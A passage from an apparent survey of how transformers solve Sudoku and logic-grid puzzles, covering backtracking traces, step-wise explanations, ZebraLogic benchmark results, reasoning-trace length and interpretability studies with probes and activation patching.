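To handle the harder puzzles, Giannoulis and colleagues trained a transformer of the same size on sequences that write out the solver's guesses. Their solver first fills every cell that the basic Sudoku rules determine. When it gets stuck, it writes a marker for that, the number of guesses now open, and then a guess. It then continues filling cells by the rules. If a cell has no possible value left, it writes a "dead end" marker and tries another value in the cell where it last guessed. The answer is the last value the sequence gives for each cell. The trained model solved 98.9% of the unfiltered puzzles. It had trained on puzzles of that kind, which the model of Shah and colleagues had not, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the guesses.

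Kniazev and Fijalkow use the terms "push" for opening a guess and "pop" for abandoning it. Other researchers have trained transformers on search traces from mazes.

A Sudoku example in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) shows how much false material such a trace can contain. The seventh cell of the top row can hold 6 or 8, and the solver tries 6. It then fills 34 more cells before it reaches a cell with no candidates, withdraws the 6 and writes 8. Each of those 34 entries follows from the guesses in place when it was made, but some are wrong.

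Traces like this could teach a model to give honest reasons for ruling out values, because a failed branch shows why a value is impossible before the model rejects it. The trace contains no such reason when a guess happens to succeed. If a solver's first guess in the three-house puzzle is cooking in house 2, its trace never shows why cooking could not be in house 1. The reader can accept the grid only because the puzzle is guaranteed to have a single solution.

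Giannoulis and colleagues got their best result by removing even the failed branches. They found that the basic rules can finish almost every random Sudoku after one well-chosen guess, and they trained a second model only on sequences containing such a guess. If a guess doesn't lead to a full solution, the program restarts and the model guesses again, with no record of the failed attempt. The typical puzzle took one or two guesses, and accuracy rose to 99.8%. But the successful sequence contains a decisive value that no earlier step justifies, so a reader has less reason to believe the answer before seeing the completed grid than if the failed branches were included.

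### Reasons attached to each step

A solver can also record why each fact follows. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns (2020) built ZebraTutor, which does this for logic-grid puzzles, and presented it in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems*. They wanted to explain solutions to people, and did not train a language model on the output.

Each ZebraTutor step consists of the earlier facts (*E*) and constraints (*S*) it uses, and the new facts (*N*) that follow from them. The constraints include the clues and two kinds of built-in rule, the all-different condition and transitivity. Transitivity links the attributes. For example, if Arnold drinks water and the water drinker is in house 2, Arnold is in house 2.

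The facts include both values that have been ruled out and relations between attributes, such as whether Eric is the cook. The three-house puzzle therefore has 54 facts to settle, nine for each of the six pairs among names, drinks, hobbies and houses, although the solution grid has only nine cells.

To explain a fact, ZebraTutor first derives a contradiction from the fact's negation, as a solver does when it checks a step. A standard algorithm then removes facts and constraints until removing any more would eliminate the contradiction. The explanation consists of those that remain, excluding the negated fact. A shorter explanation that uses different facts and constraints may still exist.

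ZebraTutor always takes the step that looks easiest to follow. It measures difficulty with the formula

cost = base + |*E*| + 5 × |*S*|,

where |*E*| is the number of earlier facts and |*S*| the number of constraints. The base is 0 for a single built-in rule, 100 for several built-in rules without a clue, and otherwise 100 times the number of clues. Ruling out house 2 for milk by clue 6 costs 100 + 0 + 5 = 105. Once milk is also ruled out of house 1, placing it in house 3 needs two earlier facts and one all-different rule, so it costs 0 + 2 + 5 = 7. A step that used clues 4 and 6 together would cost at least 210.

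Bogaerts and colleagues based these weights on their observations of how puzzles are solved. The formula penalises a second clue so heavily that ZebraTutor combines clues only as a last resort. In tests on nine puzzles from a puzzle book and a harder one about pasta, it never needed to combine them. The book puzzles took between 110 and 122 steps each, and fewer than a fifth of those steps cited a clue. Nearly all the others applied a single built-in rule to facts already found.

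Recording exclusions makes a citation more informative. ZebraTutor's steps for the milk show which clue ruled out which house, not just that the deduction needs clues 4 and 6. If Shah and colleagues' solver keeps no record of exclusions, it has to use both clues at once, so the number of clues cited for a deduction depends partly on what the solver records.

Some steps with a single clue are still hard to follow. In the pasta puzzle, one clue says that the person who ordered rotini paid $8 more or $8 less than Damon. ZebraTutor combines it with three earlier facts to conclude that farfalle does not cost $8. The three facts are that Damon did not eat farfalle and that neither capellini nor tagliolini costs $16. For steps like this it adds a nested explanation, a short proof by contradiction in which every step must cost less than the original:

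1. Suppose farfalle costs $8. Damon didn't eat it, so he did not pay $8.
2. Farfalle then doesn't cost $16, and neither do capellini and tagliolini, so rotini does.
3. The clue now requires Damon to have paid $8, which contradicts step 1.

Bogaerts and colleagues give the original step a cost of 108, the highest they found. This cost matches the formula only if the count excludes the all-different rules used with the clue.

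ZebraTutor first works out every fact that follows from the puzzle and then looks for an easy sequence of steps that leads to them, so the reasons it gives don't record how its solver found the answer. Each step is still a sound argument from facts already stated. A model trained on such sequences could learn to select the relevant clue and facts before drawing a conclusion, provided that each reason is written before the new fact.

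Even when the reason is written before the conclusion, next-token training only makes the correct text more likely. It doesn't require the network to compute the conclusion from the reason. Using a solver to reward correct steps has the same limitation.

Running time is another obstacle. The unoptimised program took from 15 minutes to a few hours per puzzle. At 15 minutes each, one machine would need about nine years to explain as many puzzles as Shah and colleagues generated.

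### Reasons added after the move

A language model can write explanations much faster. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev et al., 2026) used one to add explanations to solutions of 4×4 Sudokus, which a program had produced one cell at a time. For each move, Qwen3-32B, an open language model, received the grid before and after the move, and sometimes the previous explanation. Its instructions were to explain in one to three sentences why the new digit was the only valid option, without mentioning the "next grid".

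The resulting text reads like a deduction, but the language model had already seen the answer when it wrote it. Beresnev and colleagues checked every grid with a program, but not the explanations. The prompt was also written as if a simple reason always existed, so the model had to say why no other digit would fit even when the digit could not yet be deduced from its row, column and box.

They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to write the moves and the reasons for them, and compared it with one trained on the same number of puzzles without reasons. Some versions were trained only on correct solutions, while others were also trained on failed attempts and could return to an earlier grid.

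| Training | Test puzzles | Solved without reasons | Solved with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | mixed difficulty | 65% | 31% |
| Correct solutions only | hardest level | 48% | 20% |
| With failed attempts | mixed difficulty | 82% | 58% |
| With failed attempts | hardest level | 66% | 34% |

Adding explanations made every version worse. Beresnev and colleagues had hoped the explanations would let the model do more computation before each prediction, but in their format each explanation comes after the new grid, so it can help only with later moves. The experiment doesn't show whether the decline came from this order, from mistakes in the unchecked text, or from longer sequences.

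The same training data contains better reasons for abandoning a branch. In those cases, the target text includes the rule that the branch broke, and that reason comes from the program that detected the violation. The explanations for ordinary moves are not connected in this way to whatever produced the moves. They train the small model to write a digit and then a plausible justification for it, a habit that would make its written deductions harder to trust even if they were all true.

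## What writing the steps out does for accuracy

Beresnev and colleagues' small Sudoku model did worse when it also wrote reasons. Among general-purpose language models, those that write the most before answering solve far more logic-grid puzzles than the rest. It is harder to tell how much of that improvement comes from the writing itself, because developers also train these models differently.

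### The ZebraLogic results of early 2025

In early 2025, Lin and colleagues gave every model the same prompt and counted a puzzle as solved only if every cell was right. These are some of the percentages, using their four groups of puzzle size:

| Model | All | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (reasoning) | 81.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 78.7 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 |
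| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2 | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 32.6 | 81.3 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.8 | 39.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Lin and colleagues prompted all of these models to give their reasoning before the grid, so the table compares long traces with short ones and doesn't show how the models do without writing out any steps. It may also overstate o1's accuracy a little, because they ran o1 three times and took the best result.

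ZebraLogic calls the fall in accuracy from small puzzles to large ones the "curse of complexity". The larger of the two Llama models has fifty times as many parameters as the smaller and solves twice as many Small puzzles and far more Medium ones, but almost no Large ones. For ordinary models of that period, adding parameters evidently stopped helping once a puzzle had more than about a million possible grids.

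Lin and colleagues go further in their abstract, writing that the limitation persists with larger models and more computation at answer time, "suggesting inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". The results for the reasoning models don't fit this claim well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.5% of the Large puzzles, while the best ordinary model solved 4%. Elsewhere in the paper, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the failure to too little computation at answer time, and recommend training models to reason step by step.

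### Many short attempts or one long one

A model can spend extra computation on many separate attempts, on rechecking one attempt, or on a longer trace. Lin and colleagues tried the first two with GPT-4o, and o1-preview provides a comparison for the third:

| Method | All | Small | Medium | Large | X-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 31.7 | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, asked to recheck | 33.0 | 82.2 | 22.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
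| GPT-4o, told whether it was right | 34.8 | 83.8 | 24.6 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, 32 attempts, majority vote | 38.0 | 84.1 | 34.3 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o, 128 attempts, perfect selector | 69.1 | 99.7 | 92.9 | 49.0 | 7.0 |
| o1-preview, long traces | 71.4 | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 |

The majority vote gives each grid points for every cell, based on how many attempts agree on that cell, and picks the grid with the most points. Raising the number of attempts from 32 to 128 did not help (37.6%). Lin and colleagues also used a reward model, a network trained to rate answers, to pick from 32 attempts. This did worse than the vote, at 33.9%.

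The perfect selector counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 128 grids is right. A high score on Small puzzles is weak evidence of reasoning, because they have between 4 and 576 possible grids, and 128 random grids would include the right one for about 81% of the puzzles. On Medium puzzles, random grids would include the right one only about 2% of the time, so the 92.9% score means that GPT-4o could often find the solution, but not reliably.

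Such a selector is plausible, since a program that has the clues as formulas can check a finished grid at once. GPT-4o was poor at checking its own answers. It received a request to recheck, beginning "Your answer may be incorrect!", whether or not its answer was wrong. The first request raised its score by 1.3 points, and a second brought it back down to 32.1%. In another version, the prompt included accurate feedback on whether the answer was wrong, but GPT-4o still repaired only about one failed puzzle in 22.

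The 128 attempts also use far more text. At an average of 544 tokens each, they come to about 70,000 tokens per puzzle, while o1-preview wrote about 5,700, including its visible explanation. With about a twelfth of the text, o1-preview did slightly better overall and much better on the X-Large puzzles. Each step in a long trace can build on earlier steps, whereas each separate attempt starts over. But o1-preview and GPT-4o also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

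### Trace length and difficulty

o1-preview wrote more when the puzzle was harder. For puzzles on which the solver Z3 met fewer than 20 conflicts, Lin and colleagues found a fairly steady ratio of about 400 hidden tokens per conflict. Above 30 conflicts, the traces stopped getting longer. They suggest that the model had reached the most reasoning it could do at its size. Training might also explain the plateau, if it had seldom rewarded traces of that length.

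Abstracts of other work report something similar for different puzzles. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* uses Tents, a puzzle about placing tents next to trees on a grid. The models' reasoning effort grew with the puzzle up to a critical size, then stopped growing and in some cases fell. A steep rise in the work required cannot explain this, because a known method solves Tents in time proportional to the puzzle's size.

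A longer trace is not necessarily more accurate. The model o1-preview usually wrote more when it got a puzzle wrong than when it got one right, presumably because harder puzzles lead to both longer traces and more errors. *HyperLogic* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese-language logic problems that are not grid puzzles, tries to control for difficulty by sorting its problems into three levels. Even within a level, the relationship between length and correctness differed between models. Median length also ranged from about 15,000 tokens for Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to about 53,000 for GLM-5.3. In 99 of its 585 runs, GLM-5.3 used up its limit of 131,000 tokens without giving a readable answer.

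### What has become of the limit

Scores on ZebraLogic rose quickly after the first results. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Meituan, compares seven models on ZebraLogic and on a set of difficult Sudokus from another benchmark, Sudoku-Bench:

| Model | ZebraLogic | Sudoku-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 97.5% | 2.0% |
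| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.1% | 1.0% |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | 95.5% | 56.0% |
| o3 | 94.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5 | 92.7% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 0.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 90.9% | 1.0% |

ZebraLogic has 1,000 puzzles, 200 of them X-Large. If the test used all 1,000, a model that scored 97.5% failed on 25. Even if all 25 were X-Large, it solved 87.5% of the X-Large puzzles, compared with 42.5% for o1 and 0% for Llama-3.1-405B.

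Skaisgiris and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from January 2025, still led the official leaderboard in June 2026 with a score of 91.7%.

The seven models in the table, all from 2025, already score above 90% on ZebraLogic, so the benchmark can do little to distinguish newer models. A high score on it also doesn't carry over to every other constraint puzzle. Qwen3-235B-Thinking did best on ZebraLogic but solved only 2% of the Sudokus, while o3 solved 70%. Models solved either more than half of the Sudokus or almost none, and a gap that abrupt may partly reflect something other than reasoning, such as answer format or a length limit. Even so, the Sudoku results are a good reason not to treat a score of 97.5% on ZebraLogic as evidence of general skill at constraint satisfaction.

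Small models have caught up as well. Cheng and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Llama-3.1-405B, solved 96.04% of a subset of ZebraLogic. The percentages for all seven of their models are whole multiples of 1/480, so the subset probably had 480 puzzles, of which Qwen3-4B-Thinking failed 19.

Skaisgiris and colleagues tested the same model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, on all 1,000 puzzles, and it solved 27.5%. It solved 79% of the Small puzzles, 8% of the Medium ones, and none of the Large or X-Large ones. The main difference is the token limit, which was 4,096 in their test and 32,768 in the other. The two groups also used different sampling settings and different selections of puzzles, but these are unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 70 points.

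Judging by Skaisgiris and colleagues' figures, Qwen3-4B-Thinking must usually have run out of tokens before it wrote any grid. Its cell accuracy was 13.54%, and the puzzles it solved completely are enough to account for nearly all of that. In the other 72.5% of puzzles it got practically no cells right, although even a badly wrong grid normally has some correct cells. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of puzzles in the earlier test but got 50.3% of cells right. Running out of tokens is a simpler explanation than the one Skaisgiris and colleagues suggest, which is that long reasoning may distract a model with irrelevant details.

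The same problem affects results on the larger puzzles that Skaisgiris and colleagues created, which have seven or eight houses. With a limit of about 30,000 tokens, Qwen3-30B-Thinking solved 1.25% of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b solved none, because all its traces reached the limit first. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which doesn't write a long trace, solved 0.5% and got 14.6% of the cells right. Random guessing would get 12.5% to 14.3% right (one cell in eight or one in seven), so its answers were on average hardly better than chance.

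These results support a much weaker "curse of complexity" than the one originally claimed. Accuracy still falls as puzzles grow if the trace length is fixed, but the sharp drop in accuracy that Lin and colleagues observed at around ten million possible grids was specific to the models and trace lengths of the time. The failures on seven and eight houses come from models of modest size, most of which reached the length limit before finishing, so they don't show what a longer trace or a stronger model would achieve. NP-completeness is still a reason to expect that some puzzles will need impractically long traces, but scores on six-house puzzles can't confirm or refute this.

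### Answering without a scratchpad

Judging what written steps add requires knowing how a model does without them. Cheng and colleagues come close to measuring this by forcing the model to answer immediately. They closed the reasoning trace while it was still empty and added a line introducing the final solution, so the model had to start filling in the grid. Each model had five tries per puzzle, and a majority vote decided its answer.

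The four models tested were fairly weak reasoning models, which solved between 8.12% and 61.88% of the puzzles with their own full traces. With no trace, all four had similarly low accuracy. The best of them, Qwen3-1.7B, must therefore have lost most of its advantage over Qwen3-0.6B, which solved only 8.12% even with a trace. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that relies heavily on knowledge, the four models still differed clearly with no trace, which suggests that they could answer some questions from what they already knew.

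The forced answer is an imperfect measure for two reasons. First, the models had already learned to reason at length, and Cheng and colleagues point out that such models may not naturally answer when their reasoning is cut short. A low score could partly reflect an unfamiliar situation. Second, the grid is also text, so the model can read back earlier entries as it fills in later ones. It starts with the name in house 1, as Shah and colleagues' fixed-order transformer did. That much smaller network solved most of its puzzles this way, but it was trained only to do this. Training on long traces apparently doesn't teach a model to solve puzzles this way.

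Alibaba's Qwen3 models offer a milder comparison, because users can switch their thinking on and off. Switching it off places an empty thinking block at the start of the response, so the model goes straight to its reply. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the four-billion-parameter version scores 81.0% on ZebraLogic with thinking and 35.2% without, and the eight-billion-parameter version scores 84.8% and 26.7%. The model can still write steps in its reply when thinking is off, so these scores compare long and short written working. The larger model may have scored lower than the smaller one with thinking off because it wrote fewer steps.

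### Three explanations for the gain

Long traces could raise accuracy because the text stores intermediate results, so that a model which has written "milk is in house 3" need not work it out again. They could do so because each new token allows another pass through the network, which makes longer chains of dependent steps possible. Or the credit could belong to the training, which may have made reasoning models better at logic whatever they write. Most of the available comparisons bear on more than one of these:

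| Comparison | Puzzles solved | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, thinking off or on | 35.2% → 81.0% | the network | amount and style of text |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, 4,096 or 32,768 tokens | 27.5% → 96.04% | the network | token limit, settings, choice of puzzles |
| 128 attempts by GPT-4o with a perfect selector, or o1-preview | 69.1% → 71.4% | the puzzles | training, total text, length of each trace |
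| Shah and colleagues' transformer, fixed or solver order | 79.36% → 91.17% | network design, number of tokens | what earlier text contains |

The Qwen3 switch is the best evidence that training alone doesn't explain the gain. Both scores come from the same weights, so any general improvement in logic should appear in both modes, but most of the ability disappears when the model can't write its trace. However, the developers trained these small versions to imitate the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, which had gone through reinforcement learning for reasoning. The small models may have learned largely how to write useful traces, in which case both the training and the written text contribute to the gain.

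Training matters too. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a sister model without a thinking mode, solved 66.1% of ZebraLogic within 4,096 tokens, twice the score of Llama-3.1-405B. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives 89.3% for a model that its developers compare with others in non-thinking mode. Neither score comes with a trace length, so these newer models may have learned to write longer deductions in their ordinary replies.

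Storage and serial computation are much harder to separate, because extra passes deepen a computation only if they can use what earlier passes wrote. The experiment by Shah and colleagues comes closest to separating them. Their sequences had the same number of tokens in either order, which allowed the same number of passes, yet accuracy was nearly 12 points higher in solver order. The text's content therefore affects accuracy, beyond any effect of its length. The experiment still doesn't fully isolate storage, because the two versions trained on different sequences, and solver order may also be easier to learn.

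With 128 attempts and a perfect selector, GPT-4o solved 7% of the X-Large puzzles, while o1-preview solved 17% with far less text. This suggests that the total amount of computation matters less than whether it forms a single chain. A cleaner experiment would give one reasoning model a fixed total number of tokens and compare its accuracy when it uses them in one long trace with its accuracy when it splits them across many short ones.

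### What higher accuracy cannot show

Written steps can raise a model's accuracy without describing how it reached its answer. Shah and colleagues' transformer benefited from having the right cells to read back, although its sequences gave no reasons for them. If a model wrote the same cells with a reason after each, the entire gain in accuracy could still come from the cells.

The visible explanations from o1-preview are an extreme case, averaging 402 tokens to GPT-4o's 544 even though o1-preview solved more than twice as many puzzles. The gaps that Lin and colleagues found in the o1 models' explanations were especially common on large puzzles, where some explanations were also incorrect. The accuracy came with the hidden trace, so readers can't judge the model's reasoning by its visible explanation.

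A full trace also includes text written after the model's first complete draft of an answer, which can't have helped produce that draft. *HyperLogic* estimates that this text averages between 6,000 and 7,000 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. It may confirm the draft or lead the model to change it. A trace's total length includes both this text and the deductions that came before the draft.

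A written step can help a model solve the puzzle even if the reason given for it is false. A model that writes "milk must be in house 3, by clues 4 and 6" can use the milk's position to work out which house is Eric's, and it could do this just as well if it had cited clues 1 and 3 instead.

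## What a model represents internally while it solves

A model that writes "milk must be in house 3, by clues 4 and 6" may have reached that conclusion some other way. To find out, researchers have to examine its activations, the vectors that its layers compute. The most detailed work of this kind uses small networks trained only on Sudoku. There is much less evidence about how general language models solve clue-based puzzles.

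### Output scores, probes and patching

The simplest method is to read the scores the model gives to all possible next tokens, not just the highest-scoring one. If a model is about to write the drink for house 2 and scores "water" and "tea" high but "milk" low, it has apparently ruled out milk there. This method requires no extra training, but the scores show only what the model is likely to write next.

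A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a given fact from the activations. For a yes-or-no fact, Kniazev and Fijalkow use the formula

P(the fact is true) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the activation vector, *w* and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the probe works on new puzzles, the activations contain the fact in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The classifier has to be simple, because a powerful one might work out the answer itself from clues stored in the activations. A probe that fails doesn't prove that the fact is missing, since the network may store it in some other form.

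A probe may find information that the network doesn't use. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on an arithmetic game in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can abandon a dead end. Probes could predict from the activations whether the final answer would be right, scoring about 0.94 by the end of a trace, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers then pushed the activations in the "correct" direction while the model worked. In one set of tests on 256 problems, the best result was five wrong answers corrected and three right ones spoiled, and pushing more often mainly did harm.

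That failure doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. The model might use it to decide when to backtrack, for example, and a stronger signal that the solution is going well wouldn't provide a better move.

Activation patching tests more directly whether a model uses the information it represents. The researcher overwrites part of the activations, often with values from a run on a different input, and lets the network continue. If the output changes, the overwritten part had an effect on it. Ablation, a related test, removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with an average over many inputs. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), a study of how models read computer code, repeats a warning from earlier work that patching shows a causal contribution under one set-up and doesn't fully explain the model's algorithm. The result can depend on which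 inputs the researcher pairs and how they measure the change.

### Candidate sets in the output scores

Shah and colleagues used output scores to test whether the Sudoku model they trained in solver order tracks the values still possible for each cell. The model writes a cell's row and column before its digit, so they supplied the position of every empty cell, including those the model would not have chosen to fill next, and read the scores for the digit.

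For each cell, they took the solver's candidate set *F*, which has *k* digits, and the model's *k* highest-scoring digits, *M*. Their measure is the share of the solver's candidates that the model also picked:

overlap = |*F* ∩ *M*| / |*F*|.

If the solver allows 2, 5 and 7, and the model's top three digits are 5, 2 and 9, the overlap is 2/3. The averages rise as the grid fills:

| Cells filled | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 |
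|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 93.19% | 94.14% | 94.70% | 97.71% | 99.37% |

These numbers are much higher than the model would get if it could predict only the correct digit. If it always ranked that digit first and ordered the rest at random, its expected overlap would be 56% for a cell with two candidates and 50% for a cell with three. Its training data contained no candidate sets, so it must have learned to separate possible digits from impossible ones as a by-product of predicting the right one.

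The measure is generous in other ways. The solver supplies the value of *k*, so the model never has to indicate how many digits remain possible. When *k* is 1, the model only needs its top digit to be correct. Such cells become more common as the grid fills, which probably explains much of the rise. The averages also include only puzzles that the model solved correctly.

A model could also reach a high overlap knowing only the basic rules of Sudoku. The solver's seven strategies sometimes rule out a digit that doesn't yet appear in the cell's row, column or box. Suppose the basic rules leave four digits and the solver has eliminated one of them. A model that knew only the basic rules and picked three of the four at random would still average 75% overlap. If a little over a quarter of the cells were like this and the model matched the solver on the rest, the overall figure would be about 93%.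 Shah and colleagues don't report these cells separately, so the overlap is weak evidence that the model has learned the harder strategies.

They attribute the finding to "linear probing" in their abstract, but explain in the section on candidate sets that they trained no probe. They instead supply a cell's position, which starts new passes through the network. The model may work out the candidates only during those passes, so the test doesn't show that it keeps track of them while filling some other cell.

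Shah and colleagues give no such readout for zebra puzzles, where they measured only accuracy. The same method would work there, because the zebra model also outputs the cell before the value. But the researcher would have to choose the solver carefully. In the three-house puzzle, ruling out water in house 1 requires combining clues 1 and 5, so a solver that takes one clue at a time might keep water in the candidate set.

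### How one network finds the next Sudoku move

The model that Kniazev and Fijalkow studied writes a whole placement as one token, such as "row 3, column 5: 9". Its input lists the given digits and ends with a marker. They trained their probes on the activations at that marker, after each of the eight layers, because the model has read the puzzle by then but has not written anything.

| What the probes read | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
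|---|---|---|
| Which digit is in this cell? | 81 | about 80% |
| Is this digit still possible in this cell? | 729 | 100% |
| Is this digit present in this row, column or box? | 243 | 100% |

The perfect scores appear in the middle layers. A probe family gets credit for a cell's candidates only if all nine of its answers are right.

Kniazev and Fijalkow conclude that the network organises its information by row, column and box, the units that Sudoku's rules apply to, and not by cell. This is consistent with the perfect accuracy of the candidate probes, each of which tests whether a digit is possible in a single cell. A digit is possible in an empty cell exactly when it is absent from the cell's row, column and box. (One sentence in the paper states this rule backwards.) A probe can therefore add up the three "present" signals and classify the digit as possible if the total is zero, even if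 the network never computed the candidate set.

The similarities between the probes support this explanation. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. If each candidate probe were the sum of three equally strong, unrelated directions, for the row, the column and the box, two probes for the same digit would have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when their cells share one unit and 2/3 when they share two. Kniazev and Fijalkow measured about 0.33 and 0.65, and almost 0 for cells that share no unit.

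The information also stays available as the model writes. When they applied the same probes later in the trace, the probes' scores still separated present digits from absent ones almost perfectly. Accuracy fell towards zero only because the probes' cut-off no longer suited a nearly full grid, in which most digits are present almost everywhere. This network therefore keeps up-to-date information about the entire grid while it writes one cell. The readout by Shah and colleagues could not establish this for their network.

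#### Patching the grid

To test whether the network uses these directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow took 300 grids together with the state one move later, after the model had placed a digit *d* in some cell. They copied three components from the later state into the earlier one, those for "*d* is in this row", "*d* is in this column" and "*d* is in this box":

*x*′ = *x*₁ + Σ (*ŵ* · *x*₂ − *ŵ* · *x*₁) *ŵ*.

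Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the activations for the earlier and later grids, and the sum runs over the three unit-length probe directions *ŵ*. The patched network should behave as if *d* were already in all three units, so it should no longer place *d* in that cell.

Patching the middle of the network lowered the score for the original move by about 25, from an average of 16.8. The top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

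The 99% figure doesn't single out the middle layers, because it is already between 95% and 99% in the earliest layers, where the probes don't yet read the grid reliably. A modest push can also be enough to change the top prediction, since several cells are often ready to be filled and the training traces put them in random order. The fall in the score is more informative, because it is much larger in the middle layers than in the first few. Between 73% and 76% of the new top predictions around those layers were also legal moves on the original grid, which suggests that the patch changed the network's information about the grid without simply scrambling it. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they used only one patching procedure. An equally large push in unrelated directions would be a useful control.

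#### Suppressing digits and committing to a cell

Every layer of a transformer contains attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the text. Many heads in the middle layers of this network concentrate on one box, or on a group of three rows or three columns. They lower the scores for digits already in that region and raise the scores for missing ones.

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three of these heads by ablation. They measured how much the scores of illegal moves rose, both in the head's own region and in a comparison region of the same type:

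| Head's region | Change in its own region | Change in the comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Columns 4 to 6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| Rows 7 to 9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| Box 5 | +0.94 | −0.11 |

This is better causal evidence than the 99% figure because the comparison region shows that the damage is specific. The changes are small compared with a typical winning score of about 17, presumably because other heads cover some of the same cells.

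The last layer handles cells with only one candidate left. By that point, the correct digit already scores highest among the nine possible digits for the cell in 98.77% of such cases. The network still has to choose this cell over the others on the board, and 91 neurons in the last layer help it do so. Each neuron corresponds to one cell and fires when that cell has only one candidate left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two.

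When a neuron fires, it raises the scores of all nine digits for its cell by almost the same amount. It therefore selects the cell without affecting the choice of digit, which earlier layers have already made. Kniazev and Fijalkow checked this on 1,000 boards with two cells that each had only one candidate left. Ablating the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the correct digit's score by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59. The score for the other cell rose by 0.66.

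This network settles a cell's digit internally before it picks the cell, and it picks the cell because the digit is settled. This bears on whether choosing a cell is harder than filling it. Shah and colleagues' model has to write a cell's position before its digit, but it could also settle the digit first internally.

Kniazev and Fijalkow studied one trained transformer and explain how it makes the most common forced move. They don't explain how it handles the case where a digit has only one possible place left in a row, column or box, or how it makes guesses. They also don't fully explain how its heads come to attend to the right regions. Their evidence is therefore narrower than their description of the work as recovering an end-to-end account of how a transformer solves a reasoning task.

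### The grounds for a move stay inside

Suppose a cell's row contains 1, 4 and 6, its column contains 2, 7 and 8, and its box contains 3 and 5. In the network just described, attention heads lower the scores of those eight digits, so 9 scores highest. A neuron in the last layer then raises the scores for the whole cell relative to other candidate cells, and the model writes one token for the placement. The eight exclusions never appear in the trace because the model's vocabulary has tokens for placements, guesses and backtracking but none for ruling out a digit.

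A trace like this can accurately record the moves and their order, and the model does read its earlier placements back. But a reader has to reconstruct why each move was possible, and there may be more than one reason. The 9 might be the only digit left for its cell, and the cell might also be the only place left for a 9 in its row. Either reason would justify the move, but the neurons that Kniazev and Fijalkow found respond to the first reason.

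A language model that writes in English can give a reason for a placement, but that reason may not be the one it used. It could place the 9 by counting the digits left for the cell and then write that the 9 has nowhere else to go in the row. The grid would be the same either way. With a network as well understood as this one, a researcher could ablate the neurons for the cell and check whether the placement depended on them. To run the same test on "by clues 4 and 6", the researcher would need to know which parts of the language model combine those clues.

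### Solving Sudoku without writing anything

Some networks solve Sudoku without writing any deductions. A recursive model repeatedly applies the same layers to its internal state, so it can carry out many dependent steps without producing tokens between them. It can also revise its whole answer at any step, unlike a transformer that must commit to one cell at a time.

Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, studied two such models on 1,000 very hard Sudokus. One uses attention and has 6.83 million parameters, and the other replaces attention with a simpler way of mixing information between cells. Both normally stop after 16 steps. Krishna and colleagues let them continue to 512 without any further training:

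| Model | Solved within 16 steps | Solved within 512 steps |
|---|---|---|
| With attention | 59.2% | 87.5% |
| Without attention | 74.4% | 91.9% |

The attention model had not finished 408 puzzles by step 16, but it later solved 283 of them, at a median of 62 steps. Those 283 had looked like failures but only needed more time. Similarly, a model that reaches its token limit while writing out its reasoning can look unable to solve a puzzle.

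Krishna and colleagues measured how much the internal state changed from each step to the next, and found that it settled down after a solution but kept changing a lot in unsolved puzzles. For the puzzles that the attention model solved late, one part of the state almost always changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The median change rose from 0.24 to 0.88. This doesn't look much like filling in one more cell, but the measurements don't translate the state into deductions, so they can't show what the model worked out in that step.

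Krishna and colleagues also tested how much useful information remained in wrong answers. With a second attention model, they kept the few highest-scoring digits for every blank cell and had a program search for a combination that obeyed the rules. Keeping up to three digits hardly helped, but keeping four raised the share of puzzles solved by 22.3 percentage points. In those extra puzzles, the correct digit was among the top four for every blank. But the program did part of the solving, and it could have solved every puzzle without the model if given all nine digits.

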